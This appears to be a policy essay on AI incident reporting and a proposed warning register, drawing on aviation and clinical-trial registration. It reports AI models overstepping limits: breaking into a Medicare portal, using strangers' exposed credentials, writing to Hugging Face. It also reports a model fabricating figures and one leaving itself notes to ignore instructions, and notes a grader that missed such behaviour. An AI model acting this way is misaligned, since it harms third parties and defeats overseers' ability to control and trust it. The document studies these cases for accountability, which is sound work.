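None of these documents proves that a company did what it promised. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in a voluntary September accord with the White House to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, according to Reuters, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled. An audit would help most if the auditor checked what managers had done about each danger the company had listed a year earlier.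 An auditor who checks only that the required documents exist would not learn about a warning that staff left out of them.

### Warnings from outsiders and staff

State attorneys general sometimes write the warnings themselves. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to roughly a dozen AI companies about chatbots that had sexualised conversations with children, and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked them to commit to safeguards by mid-January.

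A letter from an attorney general warning a company about a danger puts the company on notice, as lawyers call it. The letter is dated and addressed to the company, which cannot quietly change it. If the company carries on as before and someone is hurt, a plaintiff can use the letter as evidence of actual knowledge, which matters most for punitive damages. However, attorneys general usually write after reports of earlier injuries, so their letters are advance warnings only of further injuries of the same kind.

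Such letters may also miss the next harm. xAI was among the recipients of an August 2025 letter about conversations with children, but that letter was little help in predicting the abuse of Grok's image generator four months later. The consumer coalition that predicted that abuse had written to regulators, not to xAI.

Employees can often give a more specific warning. If staff who handle the most serious risks report a substantial catastrophic danger to managers or the authorities, SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who has used it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. SB 53 comes closer than the other laws to requiring an answer to a warning, and the quarterly reports would make it hard for directors to say later that nobody had told them.

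A quarter is still too long a delay for some warnings. OpenAI's responders learned about the agents' message board on 27 June, and the agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. An engineer worried about one hospital's patients would also struggle to describe the danger as catastrophic. Since August 2026, general whistleblower law in the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but this protection helps only if the developer is breaking the Act.

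### Reports of what has already happened

Deadlines for incident reports apply only to incidents that meet a definition, and they generally start when the developer learns of the incident. California's definition broadly covers injuries and deaths from loss of control or theft of a model, catastrophic risks that materialise, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The EU code covers serious harm to people, property or rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches. A report under the code should also mention data on related near misses, so it can reveal earlier warnings, but only after something serious has happened.

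OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, has a wider scope and covers misbehaviour that hurt nobody. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had promised the framework on 5 September, the day after outside researchers published their account of the wiki incident. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model left itself notes to ignore its developer's instructions. In another, a model could not find some earnings figures, tried to use other people's exposed credentials, and then made the figures up.

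By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. (Forlini dates the earliest case to January, but Fried and Sabin mention one from October 2025.) The four cases added that week all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

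In one of the four, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the automated grader that scored its work did not consistently flag the behaviour. OpenAI's logs therefore contained clear signs of trouble from June onwards, and nobody had read them. That helps OpenAI if it is judged on what it actually knew, but hurts it if it is judged on what it should have found out.

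The newest case on the page happened on 6 October, so OpenAI found and published it within ten days. The page could not include cases from early October that OpenAI had not yet found, so it doesn't show that OpenAI now finds every case that quickly.

### The break-in at Medicare

The Australian government's experience in 2026 is a good test of these rules. In June an unreleased OpenAI model was working on a training question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and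 credentials, but did not access patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct the response to the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the breached portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

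The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI had documented the incident by about day 54, so a reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 29 days.

| Rule | Latest date for a report, counting from 12 August | Who would have received it | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | New York State | No, because it was not yet in force |
| EU code, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | The AI Office | Doubtful, because the model was not on the EU market |
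| OpenAI's framework, 6 or 12 business days | 20 or 28 August | The public | No, because it began in September |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | California's emergency office | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was likely |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | Services Australia | |

Even the fastest rule would have produced a report 57 days after the break-in, and none of the laws would have required sending it to Australia. OpenAI's framework, had it existed then, might not have been much faster, because it puts complex cases involving third parties on a slower track. Monitoring could have saved more time than any deadline, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all such training and testing.

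Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to notify the government and called the way it did so unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His complaint about the method is only partly fair. OpenAI used an inbox for security tips, where an outsider would normally report a flaw, and the agency was slow to read it. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own model and had already waited four weeks, so it could have telephoned.

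The email was also wrong on one point. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Early reports often contain mistakes like this. One reason to keep them alongside the corrected versions is that together they show how the company's knowledge changed.

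None of these rules would clearly have produced a warning before 19 June. The EU code requires developers to consider cyberattacks and loss of control, but a general scenario about either would not have given them a reason to monitor a model looking up skin medicines. California's summaries of internal risks cover catastrophes, whereas this model took statistics that the government has since made public.

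Prompt reports of earlier, harmless misbehaviour would have had a better chance of preventing the Medicare break-in. OpenAI's staff had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access on 26 May. If they had reported it within six business days, as the company now promises for simple cases, the report would have appeared by 3 June, 16 days before the break-in. The report would have described different behaviour, because the Medicare model was meant to use the web. But it might have led OpenAI to cut off live internet access during training and testing, as it did after the later incidents, which would have stopped the break-in whatever the model was looking for.

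OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident". It was new to Australia, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes it as the first breach of its kind. But OpenAI's agents had already done something similar in May, when they used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI found that out only later, so its surprise at the Medicare case may have been sincere, but the phrase does not indicate how many similar cases OpenAI's logs contained.

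### Whether a standard already existed

OpenAI attributes its late disclosures partly to the lack of a common standard. Chen told Axios that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". This argument is reasonable for misbehaviour that harms nobody, because no law specified what a developer should do when a model leaves itself rebellious notes, and a company that voluntarily discloses such incidents attracts criticism that rivals avoid by disclosing less.

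The argument is much weaker for break-ins. When OpenAI found the Medicare case, the EU code, which OpenAI had signed, had already set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches for more than a year. OpenAI could answer that the code concerns models on the European market. But the European Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki, where OpenAI's agents did less damage, so somebody evidently thought such cases worth reporting. A company also doesn't need a standard for misalignment before it tells an organisation that the company's software has broken into a server.

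Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and supported mandatory reporting (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days. Anthropic had not needed to do so, because it had found no break-ins at Australian government websites.

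OpenAI's framework remains voluntary, and Forlini notes that the company can keep cases to itself. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who called the framework "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction. Chen also accepted that unexpectedly fast progress was only part of the explanation and that OpenAI's security controls had been inadequate. Many security experts had already said that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

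### What Australia plans

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, within fixed times. Another is that it explore protections for companies that report near misses, modelled on existing rules that restrict how the government can use information companies give its cybersecurity agencies.

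Protecting near-miss reports would give companies less reason to avoid learning about failures, because they could report a harmless one with less fear of giving a regulator evidence. The mandatory rule would still depend on companies noticing their failures. Legislation is due in 2027, and the government has not yet said how many hours or days companies would have to report a failure.

The review also raised the idea of a criminal offence for a company whose AI model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Depending on how parliament drafts the offence, prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone at the company foresaw the harm. A dated list of dangers, with what the company did about each, would then be good evidence for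 the defence. But the list would help the prosecution if the company had ignored the dangers on it, so some lawyers might advise against keeping one.

Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June break-in would have violated the planned laws. The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the fullest public account of who knew what is still a set of emails and text messages that a senator had to request.

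## How a warning register could work

In the Medicare case, everyone had to reconstruct afterwards who had known what. A warning register would collect that evidence in advance. It is a dated record of predicted harms, kept so that nobody can change it unnoticed, with the institution's answer to each. No AI law in force or about to take effect requires quite this, although the EU's risk files for high-risk systems come close.

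### What an entry contains

Suppose the ward clerk who worried about the hospital's scheduling agent in March had filed an entry in a register instead of sending an email.

| Field | The clerk's entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | No. 212, 14 March | Reveals any entry that later goes missing |
| Harm, by category | The agent will misrank an urgent patient, who will be seriously hurt | Settles what counts as the prediction coming true |
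| Mechanism, if known | It seems to ignore urgency written in free-text notes | Gives engineers somewhere to start |
| Probability and deadline | 40 per cent by next March | Lets someone score the prediction |
| Severity | Death or permanent injury | Determines how soon an answer is due |
| Possible precaution | A doctor reads the lower half of the list each morning | Discourages warnings that nobody could act on |
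| Author | Ward clerk, whose name only the custodian holds | Protects the clerk, but lets an investigator find her |
| Recipient | The director of surgery | Connects the prediction to someone who could act |
| Answer | Due by 28 March | Records what the hospital decided and why |
| Fingerprint | Held by an outside custodian | Proves the date |
| Outcome | Filled in at the deadline | Keeps the false alarms |

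The entry should still count as correct if an urgent patient is misranked for a reason other than the one it gives, since the precaution would have worked anyway. The mechanism field is there to help people investigate, and an author who doesn't know the mechanism can leave the field blank.

The director could answer by taking the precaution, ordering an investigation or accepting the risk. The register has to allow directors to accept risks, because no hospital can guard against everything. A director who writes "a nurse already reads the list, and a doctor would cost $60,000 a year" has made a decision that other people can assess. A similar sentence from OpenAI's responders on 27 June would have shown why they saw no need to stop the test run.

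### Proving a date without revealing the text

A hospital could write an entry in June and date it March. To rule this out, it can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly recover a text from its fingerprint or write a second text with the same fingerprint.

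On 14 March the hospital sends the fingerprint of the clerk's entry, but not the entry itself, to an outside custodian, who gives it the next number and records when it arrived. If the patient dies in June, the hospital produces the entry, and anyone can run it through the function that made the fingerprint. If the result matches the custodian's fingerprint, that proves this exact text existed by 14 March.

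If an entry is short, an outsider could guess its text. A journalist, for example, could take the fingerprint of "the agent will misrank urgent patients" and check whether the custodian held it. To prevent this, the hospital adds a long random number to each entry before taking the fingerprint, and stores that number with the text.

The custodian could also cheat. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who described digital time-stamping in 1991, later started a company that published a combined fingerprint of its customers' documents in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, so the company could not have backdated a document without altering every library's copy of the newspaper.

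A fingerprint doesn't prove that anyone read the entry. It also doesn't stop an author from registering both "the agent will misrank patients" and "the agent will not misrank patients", then revealing only the one that turned out to be right. Investigators can catch this only if the hospital has to produce every numbered entry.

### Why the false alarms have to stay

The best-known study of missed warnings is *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Wohlstetter asked how the United States could be so unprepared when it was reading secret Japanese codes and had so many warnings. She distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the far more numerous clues that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Tokyo had asked its Honolulu consulate which ships were moored in which part of the harbour, which in hindsight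 looks like preparation for an air raid. But Japanese agents were also reporting on ships at Manila and Panama, and when Washington warned its commanders of war in late November, it named the Philippines and South-East Asia as likely targets.

An investigator who collects only the signals will find almost any disaster obvious, which is a form of hindsight bias. People who give warnings also cannot avoid some false alarms. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, analyses whether an intelligence analyst who has seen some signals should alert a decision-maker now or wait for more information. Waiting makes a false alarm less likely but leaves less time to act, so an analyst who has never raised a false alarm has probably kept quiet too often.

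Suppose the hospital's register holds 400 warnings from one year. The people who wrote them rated 30 of the harms as likely and 370 as unlikely. By the deadlines, six of the harms rated likely and two of those rated unlikely had occurred. The last column of the table assumes that each harm would cost $5 million.

| Author's rating | Warnings | Came true | Record | Expected loss from ignoring one |
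|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 30 | 6 | 20% | $1,000,000 |
| Unlikely | 370 | 2 | 0.5% | $27,000 |

The "likely" ratings were exaggerated, since only a fifth of those harms happened, but the ratings were still very informative. If the precaution is hiring a doctor at $60,000 a year, a manager who ignored a warning from the first group was careless under Learned Hand's formula, but one who ignored a warning from the second group was not. If no other warnings had been kept, both would look equally accurate after a death. Because the register keeps the others too, a court can tell whether the manager ignored a well-founded warning or a lucky guess.

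With so few harms, the recorded rates are imprecise. The true rate for "unlikely" warnings could plausibly be as high as about 2 per cent, and at that rate the doctor would be worth paying for. The records can also mislead because a harm that somebody prevented looks like a false alarm. If the hospital had fixed ten of the 30 "likely" faults in time, the six harms would have come from the 20 warnings it left alone, a rate of 30 per cent rather than 20. The outcome field therefore needs a separate category for warnings that somebody acted on.

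### What happened when medicine registered its predictions

Researchers who run clinical trials have to name their primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment, in a public register. Otherwise they could measure 20 things and announce the one that improved. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered, and only two (8 per cent) showed one. Twelve of those 25 showed a benefit on some other measure, so researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of them if they had been free to choose the outcome.

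Registration probably explains less of this fall than it appears to. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the American register opened, so many must have been under way before they could register. Reporting standards were also rising, and researchers may have had fewer good new heart drugs to test.

A later study, *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017), offers better evidence because it compares what researchers published with an independent reading of the same data. It covers 183 trials behind new American drugs for heart disease and diabetes, before and after a 2007 law made registration compulsory. The share of trials that were registered rose from 70 to 100 per cent, and the share of published trials whose conclusion agreed with that of the government's reviewer rose from 84 to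 97 per cent. Part of that second rise could be because the later drugs worked better, which left less to hide. But there was also a large improvement among the small number of published trials that the reviewer had not judged positive. Researchers presented 15 of 17 of these as positive before the law and two of seven after it.

People can get around a register by changing their entries. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues checked a random sample of 292 German trials against every past version of their register entries. In 161 of them (55 per cent), the primary outcome had changed at some point, though often only in detail, and just two of the publications from those trials mentioned the change. In 41 trials, the publication matched the latest entry, so only a reader who looked at the older versions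 could have noticed the change. A warning register that let a company quietly edit its entries would have the same weakness, which is a strong reason to fingerprint every version.

Somebody also has to compare the predictions with the results. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. The team found unexplained discrepancies in 58 of them and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two published none. All five had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report such changes.

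The machine learning conference NeurIPS tried something similar in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Authors did not have to give a probability or a deadline, and nobody had to reply or check later whether the harm had happened. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected that year's statements, concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. The statements may have made some researchers think, but they would be of little use for testing a claim that a harm was a surprise.

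### Confidential reports in aviation and hospitals

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines.

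The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying NASA to collect confidential reports. NASA was a good choice because it does not punish pilots. NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix the hazards reported.

The pilot gets limited protection in return for reporting. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had a clean record for five years and filed the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA time-stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name and returns it as a receipt, which the pilot can use to prove that they reported. Because NASA keeps no copy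 of that part, it cannot reveal who filed the report.

Denmark went further in August 2001 by making reports compulsory as well as confidential, and by banning prosecutions based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports about flight operations had risen by more than 75 per cent. Because the duty to report and the protection from prosecution began together, nobody can tell which of them caused the increase. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and NASA concedes that it cannot know how many accidents its own system has prevented.

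Stronger legal protection for reports has worked much less well in hospitals. A 2005 American law lets them report errors to specialist patient safety organisations, and generally keeps those reports out of lawsuits. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the scheme had helped some hospitals but had fallen short nationally. Some hospitals do not trust the protection, partly because state courts interpret it in different ways. In 2022 only three of the organisations sent data to the national database. Hospitals' own systems had also missed 49 per cent of the harm that the inspector general found in a sample of patients, so hospitals had no reports of that harm to share. In Illinois, only six of 56 hospitals in a surgical group joined its protected scheme, and *Development of the Illinois Surgical Quality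 Improvement Collaborative (ISQIC)* advises others not to try it because of the paperwork.

Patient advocates told the inspector general that some hospitals may report an error solely to hide it from the family. The review did not verify this, and it interviewed staff from only four hospitals. But any scheme that makes a document secret because of where somebody sent it creates this risk. Both systems were designed to help people learn from mistakes, so they remove names and limit what courts can see. A warning register has to keep a record of who told whom, so it is harder to persuade people to use it.

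### Whether records teach companies not to write

A register would give a plaintiff's lawyer a numbered list of everything the company had been warned about, so many company lawyers would advise against keeping one and might tell staff to raise worries by phone. This is the most serious objection to the idea, and recent court cases suggest companies do respond to discovery this way.

The clearest findings concern Google. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing antitrust cases over Google's app store, found that the company had a legal duty to preserve evidence but had let employees decide whether to save their internal chats, which otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. He later allowed the jury to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in a separate antitrust case about search, wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather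 effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no penalty, because the missing messages would not have changed his decision. Both cases were about competition, but a company that can teach its staff to avoid certain words about rivals could also teach them to avoid certain words about injuries.

The evidence about Meta is more relevant but less settled. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality after a whistleblower leaked internal research in 2021. Meta said this was a false narrative built from a few examples, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. The following month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold some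 of its lawyers' advice about research on teenagers, because the lawyers had apparently advised researchers to limit what they wrote to reduce the company's liability. Meta said the conversations were routine and that it had deleted no findings.

Not writing things down also has drawbacks. Engineers need written communication to repair a complicated system, and a company that keeps no record of its precautions cannot show a jury that it took any. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. That is probably true for a company that acts on its warnings. Lawyers' advice to stay silent is still sound for a company that doesn't, so a voluntary register would mostly attract companies that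 already act on warnings and need the register least.

### Making it safer to write than to stay silent

Legal privilege is the most obvious protection for the register, but also the worst, because a company whose lawyers ran the register and could keep it secret could tell a court that nobody foresaw the harm while withholding the entry in which someone predicted it. A better rule would keep the register sealed unless the company disputes that the harm was foreseeable, and would then require it to disclose every entry, including false alarms. US courts already apply a similar principle when a party relies on its own state of mind but claims privilege over the documents that would reveal it.

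Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the US rule against using later safety improvements to prove negligence, protects only changes made after the injury in the lawsuit. It does not cover the clerk's warning in March, and it would not cover a partial repair in July if a second patient were hurt in August and sued. A legislature could extend the rule to any precaution taken in response to a registered warning, so that trying to fix a fault would never count against the hospital.

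A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it follows certain rules. Rane would consider one for developers who volunteer information about dangerous behaviour, but only in low-risk or extraordinary cases. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1957 law that caps the liability of American nuclear operators, and suggest that a cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict documentation. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the damage. It would also leave victims unpaid and give the developer less reason to be careful. The FAA's bargain is a better model because it waives the punishment but still records the finding. A developer that answered a warning on time, gave its reasons and did what it promised could be exempt from punitive damages for that risk, but would still compensate anyone hurt.

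These protections won't help much if companies are still safer writing nothing down. Courts can punish a company that deliberately deletes messages, but they have no comparable remedy when nobody wrote any. A legislature could require courts to presume that the general kind of harm was foreseeable if a company kept no register, unless the company proved otherwise. In the earlier example, only 40 per cent of the families who sued the scheduling agent's developer could prove their case. If the presumption doubled that, the share of all victims who succeeded would rise from 19 to 38 per cent, above the 24 per cent at which testing pays.

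The presumption does more than any of the protections to answer the lawyers' objection, because it puts a company that keeps no records at a disadvantage. It could be unfair to a small firm that had never heard of the duty, so it should apply only to companies above a certain size or to dangerous uses. A company could also try to avoid the presumption by keeping an empty register. The presumption should therefore lapse only if staff and outside testers were able to file entries and somebody answered them.

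### Who would run it, and how people would cheat

The company would keep the texts, and the custodian would keep the fingerprints, numbers and dates. A regulator that approves AI systems would be a poor custodian, because it may also want a harm to count as unforeseeable. So would a research group that relies on developers for access to their models. An accident investigator with no role in approving systems, or a national standards laboratory, would have less at stake. The regulator could pay it to do the job, as the FAA pays NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

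Storing fingerprints would take very few resources, but checking outcomes would take more. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours for each trial. At four hours each, the hospital's 400 warnings would take 1,600 hours, or about one person's working year. A smaller hospital could have the custodian check a random sample.

The easiest way to cheat is to flood the register with warnings. Employees might register every conceivable danger to protect themselves, or managers might encourage them to, so that any warning the managers ignored was one of thousands. A language model could write those thousands in an afternoon. The custodian can discourage exaggeration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the harm occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If two of 100 registered harms happen, an author who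 gave each a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25, while one who gave each 2 per cent scores about 0.02.

But scores could deter the people whose warnings are most needed. A nurse whose warnings of deaths are wrong nine times out of ten is still worth listening to, but she would stop writing them if a bad score affected her pay. Managers should therefore see scores only for groups of authors. Scoring also fails for the worst harms, which happen too rarely for anyone to build up a track record. For those harms, a court would have to rely on the reasons given in the entry and the quality of the answer to it.

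Vague entries can also be misused. A developer could register "the agent may behave unexpectedly" and later cite it as proof of having considered everything, and a critic could use the same sentence to claim to have predicted any failure. Requiring each entry to include a precaution removes many vague entries. The custodian can test the rest by showing an entry to someone who has not followed the news, along with descriptions of five incidents, only one of which happened. If that person thinks the entry predicted all five, it should not count as a warning of any of them.

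Finally, a manager could tell the clerk not to file. She should therefore be able to send her entry's fingerprint straight to the custodian and keep the text and a stamped receipt, as pilots do. The law should protect her for holding a copy. If the hospital later produced its register without No. 212, the custodian's list would show that the entry was missing, and the clerk could supply it.
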